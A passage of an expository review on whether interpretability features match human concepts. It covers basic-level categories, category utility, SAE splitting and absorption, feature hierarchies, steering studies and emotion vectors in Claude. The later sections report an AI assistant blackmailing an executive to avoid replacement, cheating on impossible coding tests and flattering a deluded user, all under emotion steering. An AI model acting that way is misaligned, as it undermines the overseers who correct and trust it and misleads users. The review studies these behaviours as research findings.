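One of Rosch's participants was an aircraft mechanic, whose answers about aeroplanes were quite different from everyone else's. Tanaka and Taylor followed this up with 12 dog experts and 12 birdwatchers, all with at least ten years' experience. Each group served as novices in the other's field. The participants listed features of animals, dogs, birds, four dog breeds and four kinds of bird. Tanaka and Taylor counted a feature as new if the person hadn't already listed it at a broader level, so "has wings" was new for "bird" but not for "robin".

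Tanaka and Taylor found that, outside their own field, experts listed many more new features for the basic category than for the narrower ones. Within their field, they listed almost as many for a robin or a beagle as for a bird or a dog. They also used narrow names as often as basic ones there and classified pictures equally fast at both levels. Expertise therefore gave them a second level that worked as well as the basic one.

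Culture may matter for similar reasons. The anthropologist Brent Berlin collected evidence that the first plant names to develop in a language are for kinds such as oak and maple, whereas Rosch's American students treated "tree" as basic. Berlin studied names and Rosch studied listed attributes, so their findings don't directly conflict. But a student who can't tell an oak from a maple can list few attributes for either. As Tversky and Hemenway point out, researchers have found regularities in how different languages classify things, so cultures don't divide the world arbitrarily. Still, the most useful level seems to depend partly on what people know.

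### Category utility

A researcher who wants to test features against the basic level needs a number. Rosch and colleagues used *cue validity*, the probability that something belongs to a category given that it has a certain property, and added up these probabilities over the category's properties. In 1985 the psychologists Mark Gluck and James Corter proposed a measure called *category utility*:

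$$\mathrm{CU}(C)=P(C)\sum_f\big[P(f\mid C)^2-P(f)^2\big]$$

Here $P(C)$ is the share of all items that belong to category $C$, $P(f\mid C)$ is the share of its members that have property $f$, and $P(f)$ is the share of all items that have it. If someone attributes $f$ to members of the category at the rate $P(f\mid C)$, the probability that they correctly attribute it to a given member is $P(f\mid C)^2$. The sum is therefore the expected number of extra properties they would guess correctly from knowing the category. Multiplying by $P(C)$ lowers the score of categories that apply to only a few items.

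In a collection of two robins, two sparrows, two trout and two salmon, all eight animals breathe, the birds have wings and feathers, and the fish have fins and scales. Each of the four kinds also has one mark of its own, such as the robin's red breast. For the whole collection, breathing contributes 1 to the sum of $P(f)^2$, wings, feathers, fins and scales contribute $(1/2)^2$ each, and the four marks contribute $(1/4)^2$ each, for a total of 2.25. Among the birds alone, breathing, wings and feathers contribute 1 each, and the robins' and sparrows' marks contribute $(1/2)^2$ each, for a total of 3.5.

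| Category | Share of items | Sum for the category | Gain over 2.25 | Category utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 1 | 2.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Bird | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| Robin | 0.25 | 4 | 1.75 | 0.4375 |

The middle level is best. We learn nothing new from being told that one of the eight items is an animal. Being told that it's a robin tells us the most, but only a quarter of the items are robins.

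Cue validity also favours "bird" if we count only the properties that all members share, with scores of 1 for animal, 2.5 for bird and 2.25 for robin. But if we also count properties that only some members have, "animal" scores 9, because anything in this example with wings, fins or any other listed property is an animal. Category utility avoids this problem.

It can also reproduce the effect of expertise. If an observer knows $m$ marks for each kind instead of one, the score is $0.5+0.125m$ for "bird" and $0.25+0.1875m$ for "robin". The scores are equal at four marks, and "robin" scores higher at five or more.

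To score a feature, a researcher would treat the inputs that activate it as the category. A feature active on all four birds and nothing else would score 0.625. As with similarity, the score depends on which properties are listed, and a different list could favour a different level.

### How features split and absorb one another

SAE training also affects how broad or narrow features are. Suppose that a model represents a robin as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, $b$ for bird and $r$ for robin. An SAE with a separate feature for each would need an activation of 1 on both, a total of 2. A single feature pointing along $(b+r)/\sqrt2$ could rebuild the same activity with an activation of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. The sparsity penalty is lower with the combined feature because fewer features are active and their total activation is smaller.

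A larger SAE may replace a general bird feature with separate features for robins, sparrows and other kinds, which researchers call *feature splitting*. Or it may keep a feature that seems to represent birds but doesn't activate on kinds that have their own features, such as robins. This is called *absorption*. In the example with eight animals, such a feature would activate only on the two sparrows, and its category utility would fall from 0.625 to 0.4375.

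Absorption is a practical problem for anyone who uses features as detectors. If a narrow feature for lying about test results absorbed those cases from a general deception feature, the general feature would not activate on them. A sample of the general feature's strongest activations wouldn't reveal the gap, because every passage would still be about deception.

### Whether SAEs find fixed units

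If the features change with the size of the SAE, perhaps none of them is a unit the model itself uses. Patrick Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs do not find canonical units of analysis. They found that features in a large SAE often break down into features that resemble those of a smaller one. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people.

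Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there is a fixed set after all, and that small SAEs recover only part of it. They assume that a model's activity $f(x)$ for an input $x$ has the form

$$f(x)=A\,z(x)$$

where the columns of $A$ are directions and $z(x)$ lists how strongly each feature is present, with no more than $K$ features present at once. They proved that if such a description exists and the inputs combine features in enough ways, no other exact description can use fewer than $K$ features per input. Any exact description with fewer features in total must sometimes use at least $2K$ for a single input. They call the features in this unique description *atomic*.

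Peng and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, an SAE too small to hold every atomic feature will recover the most common ones, and that larger SAEs will recover more. They use an example about pets to explain why features nevertheless seem to split. Suppose the atomic features are pet, dog and cat. With room for only one feature, an SAE learns a general pet feature. With room for two, it does best with a pet-and-dog feature and a pet-and-cat feature, so the general one disappears. With room for three, it can learn all the atomic features, and the general one returns.

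They tested the theory on two text-embedding models, which are used for tasks such as search. For each model, they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on about 90 million texts. About 70 per cent of the features in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger SAE. For SAEs with 32,768 features, the share was 48 per cent for one model and 39 per cent for the other. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their features, compared with at most 15 per cent for directions found by principal component analysis, a standard statistical method.

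The missing general feature did return in some cases. For each SAE, the researchers found the feature that best detected words beginning with "a". The table shows how often it activated on three groups of these words:

| Features in the SAE | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The largest SAE also had separate features for the narrower groups. But the dip in the middle disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active features per text as the largest. Splitting may therefore come mainly from too strict a limit on active features, so a split category doesn't show that the model itself has only the narrower groups.

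Another test used the names of 123,495 species, classified at six levels from kingdom to genus. At every level, single features identified the categories best in the two largest SAE sizes. The same SAE can therefore contain both broad and narrow features.

This is good evidence that many features are not accidents of an SAE's size, but it doesn't extend to all of them. When the researchers retrained the same SAE from a different random start, 87 per cent of features matched at a size of 4,096 but only 54 per cent at 32,768. They also haven't yet tested the theory on the activity inside a model as it writes. Being atomic also wouldn't make a feature a concept. The theory predicts that an SAE will find the features most common in the training text, and "begins with a" is common and stable but isn't a category people reason about.

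### What a hierarchy of features requires

Broad and narrow features that coexist also need to be related in the right way. Every robin is a bird, so a robin feature should not be active without a bird feature. Grandien and colleagues turned this idea into seven requirements for features learned from images and gave each requirement its own measure. They call the more general feature the parent and the more specific one the child.

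| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Features are interpretable | Monosemanticity score (how alike the activating images are) |
| Children are more specific than parents | Share of pairs in which the child has the higher monosemanticity score |
| Children of the same parent are alike | Similarity between the images that most strongly activate them |
| An active child implies an active parent | Share of the child's images that also activate the parent |
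| The parent is at least as active as the child | Share of images activating both in which this holds |
| An active parent usually has an active child | Share of the parent's images that activate at least one child |
| Parent and child activations rise together | Rank correlation between the parent and its most active child |

They expect the last three to hold on average, not for every image. A photograph may clearly show a racket without showing whether it is for tennis or squash, so the tennis feature can reasonably be weaker than the racket feature.

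Grandien and colleagues compared six types of SAE. The simplest, TopK, keeps only the 64 most active features for each image. Of the two Matryoshka SAEs, one learns to reconstruct images with several numbers of active features, and the other with nested sets of features of increasing size. EWG-SAE puts features into groups and penalises activity in some groups more than in others. MP-SAE selects features one at a time, each to reconstruct what the previous ones missed. H-SAE has a built-in hierarchy of 361 parents with 16 children each.

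For every type except H-SAE, the researchers had to construct the hierarchy after training. They linked two features if the parent was active in at least 90 per cent of the cases in which the child was, giving strong activations of the child more weight. They then removed very small groups, parents with too many children, and links that skipped a level. These are the results for SAEs trained on CLIP, averaged over three training runs:

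| Type of SAE | Features in the hierarchy | Parents | Features at the third level or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| Matryoshka, nested numbers of active features | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
| Matryoshka, nested sets of features | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 3 |
| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |

Each SAE had about 6,140 features, and every hierarchy except H-SAE's covered about half of them at most. Most hierarchies had two levels. The first Matryoshka type had more, but while its second-level features were clearly more specific than its first-level ones, specificity hardly increased below that. About 1,700 of its features may also be duplicates, because they overlapped heavily with another child of the same parent.

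H-SAE shows that imposing a hierarchy on features doesn't make it meaningful. Its parent and child features were active together, as its design ensures, but the children were usually less coherent than their parents. One parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, while its children had no clear connection with either. The coherence test doesn't seem to be at fault, because 94 per cent of the parent-child pairs in ImageNet, an image collection with a human-made hierarchy, passed it.

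All the types that produced a hierarchy also had a problem that Grandien and colleagues call *soft absorption*. The parent stays active along with the child but weakens as the child strengthens. A clear picture of a robin might activate the robin feature at 0.9 and the bird feature at only 0.2, while a blurred one activates them at 0.3 and 0.7 (the numbers are invented). Average correlations between parents and children were positive, but every type had many parents with a negative correlation.

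Soft absorption would also distort the typicality test. Robins are very typical birds and common enough to have their own feature, so a bird feature might respond less to them than to an obscure bird that has no feature of its own. A poor match with human typicality ratings could then result from SAE training.

The deeper Matryoshka hierarchy sensibly divided its bird feature into kinds of bird, and divided chickens further into roosters, hens and eggs. But it also mistakenly put angels under birds, probably because of their wings and feathers. Another parent feature covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, with billiards split into two further features. These are linked by the word "pool" in CLIP's training captions, not by their appearance.

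Grandien and colleagues explicitly allow their hierarchies to include specific aspects of a thing as well as its kinds, so "egg" can fall under "chicken" and "tennis racket" under "tennis". Rosch's hierarchies were stricter. Every member of the narrower category had to belong to the broader one, which rules out both examples. Features that are active together may represent a thing and one of its kinds, a thing and one of its parts, or two things that often occur together, so a researcher needs further evidence before treating a link as "is a kind of".

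Even in a perfect hierarchy, the basic level wouldn't be at a fixed depth. Wang and Cottrell needed basic-level categories from ImageNet and found "dog" at height 5 of its hierarchy, "fish" at height 9 and "wolf" at height 2. So they asked people to classify all 1,860 categories as basic, broader or narrower, and settled some of the disagreements by hand.

### What vision-language models call things

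Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) took a simpler approach in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*. They prompted two models that accept images, Llama 3.2 Vision (11B) and Molmo 7B-D, to describe the main subject of each of 28,250 photographs in as few words as possible. The photographs came from 565 categories, and they counted how often a model's answer contained the name of the photograph's category. They then repeated the test with a prompt that told the model to name the relevant kind of expert, say that it was one, and answer as that expert.

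| Model | Ordinary prompt | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 60% | 54% |
| Molmo | 52% | 49% |

Both models also used basic-level names somewhat more often for living things and other biological categories than for non-biological ones (64 versus 58 per cent for Llama, 55 versus 51 per cent for Molmo). Sawyer and colleagues see the same pattern in people, and conclude that the models learned human habits of categorisation from their training data.

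The evidence for this is fairly weak, even as evidence about naming. The dataset's makers chose its categories partly by how often people use the words, so a model that tended to use common words would score well. Word matching is also a crude test, because "kitchen table" would count as basic for containing "table", while a correct synonym would not count. The expert prompt made models use some of their 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) to introduce themselves, which may explain part of the drop.

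A more serious problem is that a name doesn't show what the model represents. A model that outputs "bird" may have separate features for birds, robins and animals and produce the word that people would normally use. Or it may have no single bird feature and derive the word from features for wings, feathers and a beak. The expert prompt changed the models' answers with one instruction and no further training, whereas Tanaka and Taylor's experts had spent at least ten years learning to distinguish breeds or species. Any information the models had about narrower categories was therefore already there when they were outputting "bird".

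To find out which levels a model represents, a researcher would have to examine its activity while holding its answer constant. For example, the researcher could show it robins and sparrows, all of which it labels "bird", and test whether its features still distinguish them.

### Whether the basic level marks real concepts

The best argument for the basic level is that it helps with more than naming. Wang and Cottrell trained an image classifier first on 308 basic-level categories and then on ImageNet's 1,000 mostly narrower ones. The classifier's top five guesses included the right answer for 82.14 per cent of images, compared with 81.17 per cent when the first stage used randomly chosen categories and 81.16 per cent when both stages used all 1,000. The advantage of about one percentage point is small, but it suggests that basic-level categories capture something about the images and not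 only about English. The findings on infants, shapes and movements support the same conclusion.

The basic-level findings support the basic level as a good place to start learning, but they don't show that a concept has to be at that level. Children who master narrower categories at five and a half are surely acquiring concepts, and so is a birdwatcher who learns to recognise a new species. "Animal" is also a concept, even though animals have no common shape. Rosch and colleagues compared three levels of categories, and people had and could name the categories at all three.

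Category utility leads to the same conclusion, because the level that scores highest depends on which other items are in the set. The table shows the earlier calculation repeated for the four birds alone, and for the eight animals plus eight stones that have none of the listed properties.

| Category | Four birds | Eight animals | Eight animals and eight stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0 | 0 | 0.84 |
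| Bird | 0 | 0.625 | 0.73 |
| Robin | 0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.43 |

"Robin" scores highest when all the items are birds, "bird" when they are different kinds of animals, and "animal" when they include stones. The scores change because somebody needs to tell different things apart, while the concepts stay the same. If a feature needed a high score to be a concept, a bird feature would stop being a concept whenever a researcher tested it only on pictures of birds.

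The basic level is therefore a better guide to how specific a report should be than to what counts as a concept. A summary for the general public might say that a model recognised a bird, while a report for ornithologists should name the species. A safety team may need both a general deception feature and narrower ones for particular kinds of lie. Researchers could use category utility to help choose among these features if they calculate it over the cases their audience has to distinguish.

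A feature at any level should cover the category in its label. A bird feature that doesn't activate on robins has the wrong label, even if "bird" is the right level for the audience. But the model may still represent robins as birds. In one of Peng's SAEs with 2,048 features, the feature for words in "ab" pointed mostly along the "ab" direction from the largest SAE, with a weight of 0.85, but also along the general "a" direction, with a weight of 0.36. The narrow feature had absorbed some of the general one's content. Similarly, a robin feature that has absorbed "bird" may still add the bird direction to the model's activity, and later layers could use that direction to infer that a robin lays eggs. Activations alone can't show whether they do, so a researcher would have to remove the direction and see whether the inference fails.

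## Whether a feature does the work of the concept it is named after

We can test whether a feature meets the functional-role standard by removing it and seeing whether an inference fails. Meeting the standard depends less on which inputs activate the feature than on what the model does because the feature is active. A coffee feature could meet the standard even if the inputs that activate it had little in common.

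### Concepts as roles

This standard rests on what philosophers call functional-role semantics, the view that a concept's content depends on what leads a person to apply it, what they infer from it and what they do as a result. Logical concepts fit the account best. Someone who has the concept *and* will infer "it is cold and wet" from "it is cold" together with "it is wet", and will infer either part from the whole. It is hard to see what else having the concept could require. The account also explains why "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" can express different concepts, since a reader who doesn't know that both names refer to the same man will draw different conclusions from each.

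"Coffee" has no such short list of rules. People connect it with caffeine, breakfast, Brazil, insomnia and hundreds of other things. If every connection helps to determine the concept, two people share it only when all their connections match. Suppose each person has 500 connections, and they have a 99 per cent chance of agreeing on each one, independently of the rest. The chance that they agree on all 500 is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7 per cent.

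This problem is called holism, and the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised it as an objection to functional-role semantics in 1992. If no two people share a concept of coffee, then two people can't disagree about whether coffee stunts growth, because each is thinking about something different. There would also be no single human concept for a model's feature to match.

A defender can reply that only some connections count, perhaps that coffee is a drink but not that it goes with breakfast. Quine argued in 1951 that no principled line separates what is part of a word's meaning from what people merely believe about its object. A defender can also reply that two people's concepts need only be similar. But to compare the roles of their coffee concepts, we have to know whether the "caffeine" each person connects with coffee is the same concept, which raises the original question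 again.

Holism is less of an obstacle with language models, because the inputs and outputs of a concept's role are public text. A researcher can specify "four espressos at dinner" as an input and "couldn't sleep" as the output without first settling whether the model shares anyone's concept of caffeine. But the researcher still has to choose which connections to test, and two researchers who choose differently may reach different conclusions about the same feature.

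### Categories held together by a goal

Some categories have a clear role even though their members hardly resemble one another. In 1983 Barsalou studied categories that people make up to achieve a goal, such as things to save from a burning house. This category includes children, pets, photograph albums and jewellery. A photograph album looks more like a telephone directory than like a dog, but the category includes the dog and excludes the directory. Its members belong together because they are hard to replace and someone can carry them out of a fire.

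Barsalou found that people's memory for these categories was much weaker than for ordinary ones such as fruit, which fits the idea that people assemble these categories when needed. Even so, some members were better examples than others, and these differences were as marked as in ordinary categories.

A feature for "things to save from a fire" would score poorly on a coherence test, because an encoder would place a child and a necklace far apart. Under the functional-role standard, it would qualify if it led the model to recommend taking both. But a model may also assemble such a category as needed, by combining what it represents about value, weight and danger. In that case, failing to find a feature for the category would be weak evidence that the model can't use it.

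### Freiesleben's two conditions

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, offers a definition that researchers can test. A part $U$ of a model represents a concept $C$ if it meets two conditions:

- **Activation:** $U$ is active when the model receives instances of $C$.
- **Manipulation:** removing or changing $U$ removes or changes the functional role of $C$ in the model's predictions.

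On Freiesleben's account, part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can no longer solve common addition problems without it. The part can be a single variable or a combination of several, so directions and SAE features can qualify. Freiesleben also allows for degrees. For example, a child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones has learned addition less well than one who can do both.

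Image classifiers seem to contain units that meet the activation condition but not the manipulation condition. Network dissection matched as many as 37 units in one network to the concept "airplane". In a follow-up study that Freiesleben cites, removing units lowered performance on the affected class by only about 8 per cent on average. The loss reached 50 per cent in one extreme case. Freiesleben counts this as evidence that the units do not represent the concepts.

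That conclusion may be premature, because the units could be backups for one another. If a network answered "airplane" whenever any one of the 37 was active, removing a single unit would change nothing, even though each unit could produce the answer alone. Removing all 37 at once would be a better test. Freiesleben predicts that this would also do little damage.

A feature can also meet the manipulation condition without meeting the activation condition. For example, a feature for working late at night would be inactive in most passages about coffee, but turning it up might well make the model mention coffee more often. Manipulating the feature would then change the role of coffee in the model's predictions, but it would be a mistake to call it a coffee feature.

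As worded, both conditions also admit features that aren't specific to the concept. Ronge and colleagues found that a Llama 3.1 feature labelled as being about climate change activates on 96.67 per cent of all tokens. It is therefore active in nearly every passage about coffee, and removing it could easily disrupt what the model writes about coffee. To exclude such features, a researcher needs two comparisons that the definition doesn't spell out. A feature should be much less active when the concept is absent, and manipulating it should affect that concept much more than others. A feature that meets both requirements might still work only in certain contexts and lack the concept's meaning. The philosopher Florian Boge calls such a feature a functional concept proxy.

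### Features that detect and features that steer

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored SAE features separately for what they detect and for what they make the model write. They began with the *logit lens*, which multiplies a feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into token predictions. This ranks tokens by how strongly the direction would promote them if it acted directly on the output. The symbol $\ell$ denotes the top 20 tokens.

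The *input score* compares this list with what activates the feature. For each of 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate it, the researchers took the token with the highest activation. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, the score is the share of them that appear in the list:

$$S_{\text{in}}=\frac{|\{t\in T: t\in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

The *output score* measures what happens when they force the feature on. They gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and raised the feature by ten times the strongest activation of any feature at that point. They then took the listed token that the model ranked highest as its next word. With $r$ for this token's rank, $p$ for its probability and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary, they computed

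$$P=\left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p,\qquad S_{\text{out}}=P_{\text{steered}}-P_{\text{original}}$$

Because the vocabulary is so large, the factor in brackets is close to 1 for any highly ranked token. The output score is therefore roughly the probability that the forced feature gives to the most favoured word on its own list.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, 2,600 in the smaller and 4,200 in the larger. Most features with a high input score had an output score near zero, and vice versa. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in between both scores were low. About 60 per cent of all features had an output score below 0.01, so even at ten times the strongest activation, their best word had hardly more than a 1 per cent chance of coming next.

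Two features from the smaller model show the difference. The first, in layer 8, responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering did not make the model write about anything primary, and strong steering made it repeat "school". The other, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. With the right amount of steering, the model continued "She saw" by describing a girl whose hair was a mess.

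The "primary" feature seems to signal to later layers that the last word was "primary", and they respond as they normally would, since "school" is a sensible continuation. Arad and colleagues treat the feature as a failure, which it is for anyone who wants to steer with it. A layer 18 feature for "contact", which scores fairly high on both measures, similarly made the model repeat "lenses". A low output score therefore shows only that a feature's role is not to produce the word it detects. Few concepts have that role in human thought either; the thought of a fire, for example, makes people leave the building more reliably than it makes them say "fire".

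For the same reason, a high output score is weak evidence. It shows that a feature promotes certain words, and a feature for the letters "coff" could score highly without any connection to the drink.

For practical steering, the score is useful. Arad and colleagues generated 50 short texts per feature, of up to 20 tokens each, and counted how many listed tokens each text contained. The average rose from between 0.5 and 0.6 for all features to between 1.1 and 1.4 for those with an output score above 0.9. Discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. They also used AxBench, a benchmark that grades steered text for the intended concept, fluency and obedience to the instruction, and combines these into a score from 0 to 2. These are results for the larger Gemma model:

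| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, unfiltered | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Further training on examples of the concept (LoRA) | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.08 | 1.07 |

They report a two- to threefold improvement over the SAE scores published in AxBench, which were lower than their own unfiltered scores. Over those unfiltered scores, the improvement was a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. Filtering also raises the average by dropping the concepts whose features steer badly, so it doesn't help a developer whose only deception feature falls below the threshold.

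### How fragile steering is

Word counts can miss ways that steering goes wrong, and Ronge and colleagues looked at the texts themselves. They applied Freiesleben's conditions to features in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The coffee feature from layer 18 did well on both. The test sentences ranged from one about quantum physics to one about a cappuccino in a busy coffeehouse, and the feature responded more strongly the more closely a sentence was related to coffee. Turning the feature down also worked. When asked to complete a sentence about a part of Swedish breakfast that comes mainly from Brazil, the unsteered model wrote "100% Arabica coffee", while the steered model wrote "100% natural" and went on to praise the product's vitamins.

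More abstract features could also pass. A feature for regret and mourning turned a cheerful opening about summer into a sorrowful text, and one for "would have" filled a description of photosynthesis with hypothetical statements.

Other features responded to one thing and produced another, or produced the right thing only at certain strengths:

| Label of the feature | Opening | Strength | Continuation |
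|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | "My favorite sport is" | 0 | Baseball |
| | | 1 | Soccer, then basketball |
| | | 2 | Tennis, then other sports |
| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | 5 | Coffee |
| | | 6 and 8 | Hot tea, then coffee |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | "An example for a bird is" | 0 | Hummingbird |
| | | 2, 5 and 10 | American robin |

At a strength of 8, the coffee and health feature also began to damage the model's grammar, while some other features had no visible effect below 10. A researcher who tries only one strength may therefore wrongly conclude that a feature has no role.

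Ronge and colleagues fixed the random seed and show one continuation for each setting, so some of these results could be chance. Even without steering, a model that names baseball as its favourite sport on one run might well name soccer on another. The robin is less likely to be chance, since it appeared at all three strengths. The feature may promote familiar birds rather than pigeons, in which case its label is wrong but the steering works. Ronge and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for another feature that didn't have the expected effect. When steering with a feature doesn't produce the expected output, the cause could be the feature, its label or the steering, and the output alone isn't enough to tell which.

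Labels were part of the problem. Five features in layer 18 had labels about coffee, including one for café culture and one for coffee's cultural significance. The researchers chose ten terms to match each label and measured how strongly all five features responded. The intended feature responded most strongly for only two of the five sets. A feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not respond to the word "coffee" alone but did respond to "cup of poison". It may track the position in a sentence where a drink belongs, which is a valid role but not the one its label describes.

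The two studies differ on where in a model steering works best. Ronge and colleagues had the most success in the middle layers and found that late layers had little influence, whereas Arad and colleagues found high output scores mainly in late layers. The studies used different models, but they also measured different things. A feature gets a high output score if it immediately makes particular words more likely, while Ronge and colleagues judged the subject of a 70-token text. A middle-layer feature could change the subject without directly promoting any of its own words.

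### Emotion concepts in Claude

Both studies mostly tested whether a feature brings up its own topic. A concept like desperation has a richer role, because it helps predict what people will do. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined this role in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, the fullest test of the functional-role standard so far. They studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

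They started with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, the model wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to put up a fence. The researchers told it not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the feeling through behaviour, dialogue and circumstances. They then recorded the model's activity as it read each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. They used a layer about two thirds of the way through the model for most of their analyses.

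Let $\bar h_e$ be the average activity for stories about emotion $e$, and $\bar h$ the average across all the emotions. The difference between them, $d_e=\bar h_e-\bar h$, might still contain variation that has nothing to do with emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore found the main directions $u_k$ along which activity varied in neutral dialogues, enough to account for half the variance, and removed them:

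$$v_e=d_e-\sum_k (u_k\cdot d_e)\,u_k$$

The result, $v_e$, is the emotion vector. These are directions computed from labelled text, like concept activation vectors, and not SAE features.

The vectors activate in situations that have little surface resemblance to each other, much like the members of Barsalou's categories. The "desperate" vector was active on an executive's email begging a colleague to keep an affair secret, on the model's reasoning about how much of its token budget it had used, and on the model's repeated failures to pass a programming test.

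However, some of the evidence that the vectors represent concepts is weaker than it looks. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated part of the analysis with static word embeddings, which ignore context. The original stories were not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions, written by another model from nearly the same instructions. Averaging the embeddings of a story's words was enough to pick the right emotion for 41 to 51 per cent of new stories, compared with about 8 per cent for guessing. A story about grief contains words associated with grief even if it never names the emotion, so recognising the emotion requires only knowing which words tend to occur together.

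Averaged word embeddings can't explain the results for prompts that differ only in a number. The "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers when a user reported taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol instead of 1,000, even though the user said the pain was gone and sounded equally happy in both versions. Barenholtz says that evidence about the model itself is most likely to come from these graded prompts and the steering experiments.

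### Emotion vectors and preferences

One experiment tested whether the emotion vectors affect what the model prefers. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote descriptions of 64 activities, some pleasant, some dull and some harmful. They asked the model to choose between every two of them, in both orders, which makes 64 × 63 = 4,032 questions. From its choices they computed an Elo score for each activity, the kind of rating that chess players have. On the usual scale, an activity with score $R_A$ wins against one with score $R_B$ with probability

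$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

Being trusted with something important to someone had an Elo score of 2,465, formatting data into tables had 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings had 583. The researchers then measured how active each emotion vector was on the words describing each activity. Across the 64 activities, the Elo score had a correlation of 0.71 with the activation of the "blissful" vector and −0.74 with that of the "hostile" vector.

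To test whether this was more than a correlation, they divided the activities into two groups of 32 and steered one group by adding an emotion vector to the model's activations on the words for those activities. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. If two activities had started with equal scores, the steered one's chance of being chosen over the other would change from 50 per cent to about 77 per cent with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile".

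They repeated the experiment with 35 vectors and found that the size of a vector's steering effect correlated at 0.85 with how well its ordinary activation had predicted the model's preferences. This is the study's most important result for the functional-role standard because it connects the vectors' effects under steering with their activity when the model runs normally.

It is less clear that each vector's effect was specific to its own emotion. The 171 vectors differ mainly in how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is, a dimension that correlates at 0.81 with human ratings. If representing an activity as pleasant raises its score, then "blissful", "joyful" and "content" would all raise it, and 35 vectors could produce a correlation of 0.85 through this one dimension. The experiment would then have shown that representing an activity as *good* or *bad* affects its score, without showing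 that bliss or hostility has an effect of its own.

### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

The effects on misbehaviour separate the emotions better. In one test, an AI assistant called Alex learns from company emails that another system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier version of the model, because the final one too often recognised the scenario as a test. They measured steering strength as a fraction of the typical size of the model's activity. At a strength of 0.05, the share of runs in which the model blackmailed the executive changed as follows:

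| Vector | Subtracted | Unsteered | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |

Pleasantness can't explain the whole pattern, since adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail. Adding a little anger increased blackmail, but at a strength of 0.1 the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model's output then contained few moral doubts. These effects resemble what anger and a lack of nervousness do to people, and they are much more specific than a tendency to mention anger or nervousness.

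Another test used programming tasks whose requirements no honest solution could meet. Across seven tasks, the model cheated in about 5 per cent of runs when the researchers subtracted "desperate" at a strength of 0.1, and in about 70 per cent when they added it. In the transcript they describe in detail, the steered model cheated in a calm, professional tone with no sign of desperation. A measure that counts words, like the output score, would not have detected this effect on cheating.

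Adding the "loving", "happy" or "calm" vector made the model more sycophantic. With "loving" added, it encouraged a user who believed their paintings predicted disasters. Subtracting these vectors made the model harsher.

It is unclear from these results whether the vectors act as a *concept* of desperation or as desperation itself. A person can think about desperate people without blackmailing anyone. Sofroniew and colleagues answer that a language model produces the assistant's behaviour somewhat as a novelist produces a character's. A novelist's understanding of desperation determines what a desperate character does next, so the concept's normal role in this setting includes driving behaviour. The vectors also respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters as well as the assistant's, which fits a concept better than a feeling. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) also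 interprets the study as evidence of emotion concepts, not of complete artificial emotions.

Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The vectors come from artificial stories and probably still contain some of the stories' accidental properties. Emotions are not the only causes of blackmail or cheating, which presumably involve many other representations. The vectors represent whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whereas a person who gets terrible news stays sad while reading something cheerful. A classifier trained to detect a lasting emotional state worked on the researchers' own dialogues, but in ordinary documents it responded most to passages with little emotional content. They also stress that their findings do not show that the model feels anything.

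### What a forced change can show

In all these experiments, researchers put a model into a state it had not reached by itself. The effect of an intervention doesn't show how the model normally produces the behaviour, as in the refusal example from Joshi and colleagues.

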